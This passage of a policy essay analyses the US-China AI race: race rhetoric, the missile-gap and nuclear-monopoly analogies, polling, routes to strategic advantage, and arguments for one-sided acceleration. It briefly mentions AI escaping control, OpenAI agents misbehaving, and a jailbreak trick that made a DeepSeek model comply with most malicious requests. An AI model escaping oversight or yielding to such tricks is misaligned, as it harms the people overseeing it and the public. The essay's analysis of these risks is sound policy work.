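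The case that Chinese labs seek the frontier grew stronger during 2026. The Wire China said Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 shocked people who had inferred from Beijing's interest in adoption that Chinese labs weren't chasing the frontier. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". That month, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop aims at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article didn't call for slowing down and may not reflect official policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the party sees AI as just another useful technology, like electricity.

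Most likely, the Chinese government mainly wants AI in industry, several of the best Chinese labs want AGI, and the government is increasingly willing to help them. American and Chinese labs therefore partly share the goal that a race requires, but their governments share it only weakly. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who considers himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese firms take AGI seriously, told Thompson that these firms see themselves as fast followers. He said they let American labs deal with the hard problems of safety and security first, and hope to build on that work.

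The argument that America can't slow down because China won't does not depend on China racing. A country that wants AI for its factories has no reason to stop when a rival does, and fast followers would keep closing the gap.

China's aims affect how much the United States would lose by slowing down. If China is seeking a decisive strategic advantage, falling behind could be disastrous. If it mostly wants productive factories, a delay of a few months would mean that American companies lose sales and American networks are somewhat less secure. China's aims also affect the chances of a deal, because a government with little interest in superintelligence gives up little by agreeing not to build it.

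### How the race became an argument in Washington

American talk of an AI race with China grew rapidly in 2017, after Beijing published its AI plan. In a sponsored magazine article that year, the defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the contest at least as consequential as the space race. Transformer's investigation traces how companies and officials later used the idea.

Some companies used the claim of a race to seek government contracts. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a congressional committee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Palantir, which sells data software to armies, also pressed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. Scale AI won a $249 million defense contract in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. The timing doesn't show that the warnings led to the contracts,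 since the Pentagon had its own reasons to buy AI.

Companies also cited the race to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, so the effect of the China argument is hard to judge. A year later the American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran advertisements about the race while arguing against a patchwork of state AI laws.

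In its comments on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times. Besides asking for lighter regulation, it cited the rivalry as a reason to build data centers faster, have government agencies use more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that beating China would take a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and power supply. He then started an investment fund that buys into energy, chip and data center companies and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

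Chip controls have a somewhat different history, because many of their early supporters were worried about AGI and didn't work for chip or software companies. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, a month after the first chip controls, some Biden officials came to believe that AGI was close and that whoever built it first would dominate. Nvidia also says it wants America to win, but argues that the way to win is to sell its chips to the whole world, including China. The two sides favor opposite policies mostly because they disagree about how soon AGI will come and how much it depends on chips.

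The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has called AGI the "argument to end all arguments". In discussing the race to AGI, it cites both an interview with Biden's adviser Ben Buchanan and Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI, so its criticism covers both parties.

In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the stronger claim that the story of a race to decisive strategic advantage is mostly false but could become true if people act on it. American officials who believed it would speed up AI at home and restrict chip exports to China. Chinese officials would take this as hostility and put more effort into frontier AI, which would give the Americans real evidence of a race. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America saw something like this Chinese reaction at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025. A Chinese participant said that the opening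 line of the AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

One remark at a meeting is weak evidence, and China's growing interest in AGI has other likely causes, including R1's success and lobbying by Chinese scientists. But officials and academics in China also use the language of rivalry. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Wen Gao, who called AI a "strategic commanding height" in the competition among major powers. It also quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who argues that China's lenient approach to regulation may give its AI firms a short-term advantage over Western ones. If each government loosens its rules because it expects the other to, both could end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

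None of this shows that the race is imaginary, since people can profit from a warning that is true. The critics have interests too. Nvidia would sell more chips if Washington worried less about China reaching AGI. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the think tank work behind the chip controls. If anything, that gives Transformer a reason to be less critical of them. Its article also draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so the two are not independent sources.

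A speaker's stake in a claim is a good reason to discount it when others can't easily check it, but has little bearing when they can. Anyone with enough chips can download Chinese models and test a company's claim that they are a few months behind. But when an executive tells intelligence officials about a secret Manhattan Project, they have to rely on his word or find their own sources.

### The missile gap

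The United States has misjudged a rival's effort before. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1958 American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capacity to have 100 intercontinental missiles in service in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged American fears by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret spy flights, but he couldn't publish them.

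Satellite photographs showed that the missile gap was in America's favor. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies lowered their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, and historians now put the true number of operational missiles at about four. The United States already had several dozen, plus others on submarines.

By then both presidents had committed a lot of money. Eisenhower sped up several missile programs and arranged to station medium-range missiles in Britain, Italy and Turkey. Kennedy's administration kept expanding the force after learning the real numbers, and eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. In 1967 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country had more warheads than it had planned or needed because it had been unsure in 1961 what the Soviet Union would build. The Soviet Union built up its own force during the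 1960s and had more intercontinental missiles than the United States by about 1970. The American build-up was probably one reason, and the Soviet retreat in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was another.

The 1958 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce, but politicians treated it as a forecast of actual production. People make the same kind of inference when they conclude from the quality of Chinese models that China plans to reach superintelligence first. They may be right this time, but better benchmark scores can't confirm that such a plan exists.

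The comparison fails in other respects. American analysts in 1958 couldn't test a Soviet missile, whereas CAISI can download a Chinese model and test it. The claim that Chinese labs are close behind rests on direct tests, so the missile gap is a poor argument against it. The fear was also different, because officials in 1958 thought the United States was falling behind, while most of the measurements available in 2026 put it ahead.

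Missiles also had no commercial buyers, so if Kennedy had cancelled the extra ones, nobody would have built them. American AI companies compete with each other for customers and would continue to do so even if Chinese AI disappeared. Correcting an exaggerated view of China would therefore probably slow AI much less than an accurate count of Soviet missiles could have slowed missile building.

A surplus missile also stays in its silo unless someone launches it, whereas a surplus AI model can help build the next one and may do things its makers didn't intend. An AI race based on a mistake is therefore more dangerous than the missile build-up was. But failing to notice a real race is also more dangerous, because a rival whose AI is improving itself could be much harder to catch than one that is merely producing more missiles.

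### What the public thinks

In a February 2026 survey, 63% of US adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. The question didn't mention China, so those who argue for speed could reply that people would answer differently if they thought about which country might get ahead.

The polls below test that reply in different ways. The America's New Majority Project poll is from 2024 or earlier but is included because respondents answered the same question before and after the subject of China was raised.

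| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) | Americans in the 2025 Axios Harris 100 poll | Should companies create AI slowly and get it right, or quickly despite mistakes? | 77% slowly, 23% quickly |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly, 19% about right, 16% not sure |
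| Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, April 2026 | American voters | Stricter rules even if the US may lose its lead, or not? | A majority for stricter rules |
| Pew Research Center (2026), June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | How important is it that the US leads the world in developing AI? | 43% extremely or very important, 22% not too or not at all |
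| America's New Majority Project | American voters | Develop AI as fast as possible, or put limits on it? Asked before and after considering the threat of a Chinese lead | As fast as possible: 19% before, 33% after. Limits: 50% after |

In the New Majority poll, mentioning the threat from China increased support for the fastest possible development by 14 percentage points, a large change for one consideration. Even then, only a third of voters wanted maximum speed, and half still wanted limits. The poll asked people the same question before and after the argument about China, so they may have guessed what the pollster was looking for. It would have been more reliable to have a randomly chosen half of the sample read about China and compare their answers with the other half's.

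Most of these questions are worded in a way that favors one answer. Axios's poll associated the fast option with mistakes and the slow one with getting it right, and did not mention China. The slow option won by 54 points. The AI Policy Institute did mention China in its June 2024 poll, but it asked people to choose between a "careful controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and a rush to build the most powerful systems. Few people would reject a policy described as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and the careful approach won 75% of both Democrats and Republicans, according to Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*. Pew Research Center's question favors the opposite side, because it asks whether leading is important without mentioning any downside. Even so, fewer than half of the respondents called it extremely or very important.

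Change Research's question is the fairest of these because it mentions a drawback of rules, the loss of America's lead. But few Americans think the United States is ahead. Pew Research Center reported that in the June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them about equal and 33% weren't sure. In this respect the public resembles the voters who believed in the missile gap. Someone who thinks China is already ahead may find a question about losing the lead meaningless, or may choose strict rules because the race seems lost anyway. A pollster could test whether this belief affects answers by first telling respondents how far ahead the best American models are.

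The majority for stricter rules is therefore real but less informative than it looks. Mentioning China makes some people more willing to accept faster AI development, but none of these polls shows a majority favoring it as a result. The polls also don't show how people would answer a more specific question, such as one weighing a six-month delay in American models against a Chinese lead in cyberattacks.

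Few surveys put the same questions to people in China. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is an exception. Respondents in seven countries rated how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a seven-point scale. Support was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India, where it was still substantial. The question didn't mention a rival country or any downside of regulation, so the results can't show whether Chinese respondents would accept falling further behind the United States in exchange for stricter rules.

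## What the leading state would gain, and whether it matters which state leads

Every argument for staying ahead of China needs two premises: that the state with the best AI will gain a great deal of power over others, and that it matters which state that is. Someone who doubts the first premise has little reason to take risks for a lead. Even someone who accepts it has little reason to mind which state leads if they think China and the United States would use the power about equally well.

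### Decisive strategic advantage

The most ambitious version of the first premise is that the leader would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meant an advantage large enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, adds that this depends on what everyone else has at the time. An army with rifles could have conquered much of the world in the year 1000 but could not do so now. Domination is also harder than destruction. Russia could destroy the United States with nuclear weapons, but it can't use that threat to control the American government, because it would not survive the retaliation.

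In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) led an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, mostly about a company or small team taking over the world. By one estimate in the discussion, a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else. A large state would need a much smaller increase. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if its economy tripled while the others did not grow, it would be as large as the rest put together.

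Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed in the same discussion that a very fast change in capability could give someone a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. He saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such a jump.

Most people who want an American lead fear something less than world domination. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that if Chinese projects pulled ahead and kept control of their AI, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones run by AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls this argument incomplete. For it to hold, a better model has to let one country do something to another, at scale, that the other can't detect, counter or recover from.

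### Routes from a better model to power

Cyber operations need the shortest lead, because an attacker doesn't have to build anything. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had been first to a model like Claude Mythos Preview, the Communist Party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. The company expects governments to start using new abilities of this kind within weeks. A lead of a few months might therefore be enough to break into power grids and military suppliers and leave hidden access behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses the danger that a victim could enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems.

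Defenders can block this route by finding and fixing the same flaws, as the makers of Firefox did, but they need a comparable model to keep up. They can also disconnect important systems and keep backups. If the victim has nuclear weapons, the attacker can't rehearse an attack on its nuclear command system, and has to consider what happens if the attack fails, even if it will probably work.

New weapons would take longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that AI would lead to swarms of autonomous drones, weapons thousands of times more destructive than today's, and impenetrable missile defenses. Other writers fear that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, which would leave a country unable to retaliate. AI might cut the design work from years to weeks, but the leading state would still have to test the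 weapons, mass-produce them and train people to use them. It would probably need a lead of several years to do this, unless AI also sped up manufacturing.

A rival can also respond, often at lower cost. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligent AI's attempts to neutralize a nuclear arsenal. If a state has 600 warheads that can reach the enemy and the enemy's defenses stop 99% of them, six get through. Few governments would start a war if they expected that result. The leading state would need almost perfect defenses and would have to be sure they would work that well.

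The third route is economic growth. Amodei told ChinaTalk to imagine a new country of 10 million people, all as able as Nobel Prize winners in every field, and consider what that would do to national power. Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year, which would put the leader's economy far ahead within a decade and let it make more weapons than any other state.

The leader's economy would become many times larger than the follower's only if the follower remained unable to get the same AI. Suppose two economies start out equal, and the leader's growth rises to 30% a year while the follower's stays at 5%. After ten years the leader's economy is about eight times as large. But if the follower gets the same AI six months late and then grows just as fast, the leader is only about 11% ahead. With a two-year delay the leader is about 53% ahead, which is a lot, but roughly in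 line with gaps that rival powers have lived with before.

The number of AI workers a country can run may matter more for growth than when it gets them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US-to-China compute ratio at about nine to one and expects the United States to be able to run roughly nine times as many AI workers as China. Bogaart and colleagues' figures imply a slightly lower compute ratio of seven to one. Shortages of electricity and factories could still keep either country from getting full value out of its AI workers.

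### AI research as a route

The most important route is AI that speeds up AI research, because it could lengthen the lead that all the others depend on. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quotes Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, who argues that a country behind in self-improving AI, unlike one behind in missiles, might never catch up, because its rival would have better AI for building the next AI. Anduril sells autonomous weapons, so Brose has an interest in a faster race.

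Brose's argument combines a claim about the leader's head start in time with a claim about its advantage in ability. If both countries' AI improves along the same path and one country is six months behind, it stays six months behind, but the difference in ability can grow. If ability doubles every year on some useful measure, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI 1.4 times as capable. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead makes it eight times as capable. The leader keeps that advantage for as long as progress stays that fast, and loses most of it when progress slows down.

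A lead grows only if the leader does research faster than the follower. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain in speed is smaller than the difference in compute because doubling the number of experiments doesn't double the number of useful results. Nobody has measured this effect directly. If the estimate is about right, the lead could keep growing, but because of the leader's additional chips rather than because it was first.

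Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take most of it overnight by copying models or stealing their weights and the methods behind them. The lead could also shrink if progress gets harder near the frontier, because that would slow the leader more than the follower. A lead of a few months could become decisive through faster research, but only if the speedup is enormous, the leader keeps its secrets, and it turns its models into usable power before progress slows.

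### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States once had a much longer lead in nuclear weapons, which had just helped end World War II. Its monopoly lasted from the first test in New Mexico, on July 16, 1945, to the first Soviet test on August 29, 1949. Officials soon tried to use the monopoly as leverage. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that if he kept stalling, Byrnes would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket. Their conference ended without agreement. Over the next four years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe, supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year.

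The threat was weaker than it sounded. Battle (2026), in *Atomic Cowboys*, a student essay that draws on military historians, describes an American force that could hardly have carried it out:

- In 1947 the air force had only 22 bombers able to carry atomic weapons. They lacked the range for some Soviet targets, so their crews would have had to fly one-way missions.
- A war plan from that year called for 34 bombs on 24 cities and assumed a stock of at least 100. In June 1948 there were barely fifty.
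- The civilian agency in charge of the bombs kept their number and abilities secret from most of the officers who were planning to use them.
- Target folders were out of date, and crews might not have found what they were meant to hit.
- The Soviet Union and its allies had about 250 army divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 on the Western side, and could have invaded Western Europe in reply.

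Even a successful attack might not have defeated the Soviet Union. In May 1949 a committee under the air force general Hubert Harmon estimated that the planned bombing of 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40% and kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the country surrender. A participant in KatjaGrace's discussion similarly pointed out that the Soviet Union recovered after losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942.

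*The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online post, argues instead that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, though a two-year lead probably wouldn't have been. The United States had few bombs and bombers in these years partly by choice, since it was demobilizing and President Truman was cutting the defense budget. A government set on domination would have kept production at wartime levels. A commenter on the post suspects that Washington held back because killing millions of people outside self-defense was politically unacceptable. If so, whether a lead is decisive depends partly on what the leading state is willing to do.

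The US nuclear monopoly may well have helped deter a Soviet attack on Western Europe, though this is hard to prove because nobody knows what Stalin would have done without it. But the United States had little success in making the Soviet Union give anything up, which is harder than deterring an attack.

The United States also misjudged how long its nuclear monopoly would last. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an American intelligence report in early 1949 said the Soviets would most likely have a bomb by mid-1953, and by 1950 at the earliest. They tested one within months. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes the timing of foreign bombs as a crucial influence on policy in those years. Holding the monopoly also made Truman less able to trade it away. Stimson Center's *80 Years with the Bomb* explains that once news of Soviet spying came out, he would have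 had to ask voters to give up the bomb in exchange for Stalin's promise not to build one.

AI would have to differ from the bomb in several ways to give its holder more power than the bomb did, and it probably does differ in some of them. A lab can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it has, so the leader wouldn't wait years for a usable stockpile. AI could help to find targets, which American planners in 1948 could not do. It could also help to design its successor, as the bomb could not. Cyberattacks also vary in scale, and a threat to shut down one port for a week is easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow over a delay in negotiations.

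Other differences make the AI leader's position worse. The Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, whereas China already has several hundred. The United States could also show the bomb's power without making the bomb less effective. But a state that demonstrates a new way into its rival's networks tells the rival what to repair, and if it keeps the ability secret, it can't use it to threaten anyone.

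A lead in AI is also harder to observe than a nuclear one. American and British aircraft detected the Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that there will be an equivalent for a breakthrough in AI. A leader could therefore keep making threats after losing its lead, or its rival could refuse to give way because it didn't know it was behind.

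### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who disputed Anthropic's deadline, has a theory of how countries gain power from new technology under which a decisive lead of any length is less likely. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computers raise productivity only after many ordinary industries have adopted them. That takes decades, long enough for rivals to learn of the invention, and the country that adopts it most widely gains the most. Ding argues that these technologies don't fit the older theory, in which a country rises by inventing first and dominating the new industries while their profits are high.

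Ding argues that some countries adopt a technology faster because they have more ordinary engineers, and the training and technical standards that let those engineers apply it in one industry after another. In the late nineteenth century, Germany dominated the new chemical industry. The United States was behind in much of the science, but it trained many mechanical engineers and spread machine tools across its factories, and it became the leading economy. A century later, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses made wider use of computers, and the United States stayed ahead.

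On this theory, the United States should worry less about a few months' lead in models and more about whether hospitals, factories and local governments can use them. This doesn't obviously favor China. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, although its government now prioritizes adoption.

The theory rests mainly on three industrial revolutions, a small sample, and it is about long-run economic growth. It is much less useful for understanding a few months in which one army can get into another's computers.

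AI that does research could also break the pattern. Thomas Edison opened his New York power station in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half of the power in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rebuild their factories to benefit. An AI that can do an engineer's job could plan that kind of rebuilding and train the workers, so a country might need fewer of the engineers Ding's theory depends on. Amodei accepts that some firms will take years to adopt AI, but he expects start-ups to help or replace them. If the leader's models pull far enough ahead while everyone else is still adopting the old ones, the follower no longer has decades to catch up.

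Bauschard, however, thinks Amodei's argument leaves out the minerals, factories, electricity and supply line that a drone still needs. Ding's pattern will probably stop holding first in software and research, where AI can do the whole job on a computer. It should last longest in manufacturing, where China is strongest. An American lead in models would then bring power quickly in cyber operations but much more slowly in anything that has to be built.

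### The case that a democracy should lead

The second premise rests largely on an argument about police officers and soldiers. A dictator needs many people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people sometimes refuse. In August 1991 an elite unit of the Soviet security service declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. The need for human help has put some limit on what rulers can do, though it doesn't always protect people. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government found other commanders. Anthropic warns that powerful AI may remove this limit on rulers by automating the work. Amodei adds that AI could read nearly all of a country's electronic messages, list everyone who disagrees with the government and direct armed drones against them.

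Anthropic's main evidence comes from Xinjiang, the region in western China where most Uyghurs live. It cites the security agencies' use of facial recognition, biometric data and surveillance of communications. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app used by police there. The app was linked to a central system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources, and flagged people for investigation if they did such things as use an unusual amount of electricity or avoid the front door. According to a leaked official document, the system flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017, and officials sent more than 15,000 of them to internment camps. The Chinese government says the camps were vocational training centers to prevent terrorism.

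Xinjiang shows that a government can use computers to repress people on a very large scale, but it supports the rest of the argument less well. The system directed human enforcers rather than replacing them, and the regional government advertised about 90,000 police and security jobs in the year to mid-2017. The government also did this with the technology of the time, when China did not lead in AI. A model six months or two years behind the best would presumably be enough to automate much more of the work, so an American lead would do little to protect people inside China. Amodei himself thinks AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome there.

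A lead matters more for people in other countries. Anthropic says that exports of Chinese surveillance technology have helped other autocrats suppress dissent, and it expects the leading countries to shape the rules and norms for AI. Some of that influence would come through the models. CAISI found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. But this influence depends on how many people use a country's models, and a cheap open-weight model can spread those narratives without being the best. Military power is the stronger reason to care which state has the most advanced AI. If the leading state could coerce other countries, their citizens would want to know how it treats people who can't vote its government out.

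### An AI that no state controls

The premise assumes that the leading state controls its AI. Rendall and colleagues argue that if a superintelligent system escapes control, the system ends up in charge, and it matters little whose laboratory it came from. Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's September essay, where Amodei writes that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but describes it as an obedient tool of the Chinese state when he discusses China.

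One reply is that loss of control is a risk and not a certainty, so it has to be weighed against the risk of the wrong state leading. A simple calculation shows how much depends on the second premise. Give a future in which one's own state leads and controls its AI a value of 1, and loss of control a value of 0. A future in which the rival leads and keeps control gets a value w, somewhere between the two. If s is the chance that one's own side leads and p is the chance of losing control, the expected value is

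(1 − p) × (s + (1 − s) × w)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that speeding up raises the chance of a US lead from 60% to 80% if humans keep control of AI, and that the risk of losing control is 10% at the slower speed. An official who thinks a Chinese lead is as bad as losing control should accept the faster speed as long as its risk of losing control stays below about 33%. If the official places a Chinese lead halfway between losing control and a US lead, the limit falls to 20%. If the official thinks a Chinese lead would be unpleasant but bearable, and places it nine-tenths of the way toward a US lead, the limit falls to about 12%. People who agree about the technical dangers could therefore still disagree about speed because they fear China to different degrees. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind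 seemed unacceptable.

Defenders of an American lead can also reply that the risk is higher in Chinese labs. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are good evidence about misuse by customers but weaker evidence about loss of control, since a model that helps criminals may still obey its developer. The best-known escape so far happened at OpenAI, which has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents, according to Parrack. That may be because American labs have more capable agents and report more of what goes wrong, but their record doesn't show that an American lead would make loss of control much less likely.

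### Power inside the leading state

If AI can replace enforcers, it can do so in a democracy too. A president, a general or the head of an AI company who controlled a drone army and a mass surveillance system would need far fewer willing helpers to stay in power illegally. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could create dictators at home. A long lead might make this danger worse, because no foreign state would have AI good enough to help the opposition or restrain the new ruler.

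Amodei lists democratic governments as his second-greatest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party, with AI companies further down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay summarized by The Decoder, he says democracies should use AI for defense only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic rivals. He would rule out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He is less categorical about autonomous weapons, where his main fear is that too few people will control them. Critics point to Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

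The best reply is that the United States has elections, independent courts and a press that can report abuses, and China has much less of any of these. A would-be American dictator would have to overcome these safeguards first, whereas China's rulers already have the power that the argument is about. That makes an American lead less dangerous, if the safeguards hold. Amodei himself thinks some of them are eroding, and he gives an example of a gap in the law. It might be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation held in public, which was pointless before AI because nobody could listen to them all. Legislators can close such gaps, but a policy of maximum speed gives them less time to do so.

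### Countries that trust neither leader

An official in Brazil or India may see a contest between two foreign powers, neither of which lets Brazilians or Indians vote, while Americans usually describe the choice as one between democracy and autocracy. American companies can cut off a customer abroad, and their government can order them to. A Chinese company can also cut off a customer who uses a closed model. For a country that depends on others for its AI, two competing suppliers may be safer than one dominant supplier, whether American or Chinese, so it might prefer a narrow lead to a wide one. Open-weight models also appeal to such a country because nobody can withdraw them.

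Someone who distrusts both states can still prefer that one of them lead. People in Taiwan and Chinese dissidents abroad have more to fear from a Chinese lead than from an American one. Allies also have some hold over the United States, because it relies on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories for its best chips. Amodei says he wants a coalition of democracies to be ahead, which other countries would accept more easily than a purely American lead. This aim would be more convincing if the allies had a real say in how the coalition used its AI. At the end of 2026, American companies owned nearly all of the democracies' frontier models.

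### The same argument from Beijing

A Chinese official can use the argument with the names exchanged. The United States has military bases and allies around China, has fought several wars far from home in recent decades, and restricts the chips that China needs. Amodei has written that democracies should use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". To the official, that sounds like a plan to overthrow the Chinese government, and a good reason to make sure that the United States never gets a large lead. Bauschard notes that an overwhelming American lead could look to China like a closing window, which might tempt it to act before the window shut. (Attempts to sabotage a leader are a separate subject.)

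Chinese leaders can be wrong about which political system is better and still have good reason to fear an American lead. Americans, unlike Chinese citizens, can vote their government out. Someone who prefers an American lead because they think elections make power safe doesn't have to change their mind when an official in Beijing disagrees. But the official is predicting how the United States would treat China, and Chinese officials have no vote in American elections. American voters can remove a president who mistreats Americans, though they have not always minded when a president mistreated foreigners.

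## The argument that only one side should speed up

Supporters of one-sided acceleration want faster American progress and slower Chinese progress, to keep the United States ahead. They think this would also make AI safer, because a country that is well ahead can afford to be careful. In steps, their argument is:

1. Very powerful AI is near.
2. The state that leads in it will gain great power over others.
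3. It matters which state leads.
4. The rival will not stop building it.
5. Speeding up our side widens our lead.
6. We can spend a wider lead on safety.
7. So our side should speed up, and the rival should not.

The first premise is a forecast, and people who expect AI to change things slowly, as Ding does, will object to it. The previous section examined the premises about power and about which state holds it. But someone can accept all three premises, and think a Chinese lead would be terrible, and still conclude that American haste is a mistake. Whether it is a mistake depends on what China would do, how speeding up would affect the gap between the two countries, and whether anyone would really use a lead to be careful.

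The conclusion calls for speeding up one's own side and slowing the other, but only speeding up depends on the fifth premise. A person can therefore reject that premise and still favor export controls.

### How four versions divide haste and denial

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay from June 2024, is the most dramatic version of this argument. He had worked on safety at OpenAI, which fired him that April after he raised concerns about security, according to a course guide from Aalborg University. He predicted AGI by about 2027 and vastly superhuman AI roughly a year later, according to the online *Summary of Situational Awareness*. Kannegieter (2024), a critic, quotes his claim that "the free world's very survival" was at stake. Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build huge data centers at home, powered by natural gas if necessary, and he wanted the government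 to take over the leading labs. He wanted to deny China the technology mostly through secrecy. If China stole the parameters of an American AGI, it could run the model without the American labs' precautions, and those precautions would then matter very little.

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about what AI could do for health and prosperity, but it also proposes an "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one. The coalition would secure its supply of chips, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then pressure other countries with its military superiority and offer them a share in AI's benefits. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the competition than by continuing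 it.

The entente strategy relies about equally on speeding up the United States and denying resources to its rivals, but Amodei soon said he preferred denial. He told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the United States would need some acceleration, but that the more it accelerated, the less time it would have to be careful. Export controls avoid part of this trade-off because they widen the American lead by slowing China.

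The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), by contrast, puts more emphasis on speeding up American AI than on denial. The Trump administration proposes to repeal federal rules that hinder AI, steer AI funding away from states with burdensome AI laws, and review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, began under Biden. It also wants American industry to adopt a "try-first" culture. The plan includes some denial measures, such as using location checks on advanced chips to catch smuggling and extending controls to the components of chipmaking machines. It also supports research into how models work and testing for national security risks, but none of these measures would make a developer wait. The administration wants the lead for its own sake and for its benefits, so its version of the argument mostly doesn't depend on the sixth premise.

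Almost none of the case for haste remains in Anthropic's *2028* paper. Besides denial, Anthropic asks Washington to promote American AI abroad and wants democracies to adopt AI faster, but it doesn't ask for faster training. It seeks a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would keep China from matching the new American abilities of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also argues that a large lead is safer, because when labs are neck and neck, they feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

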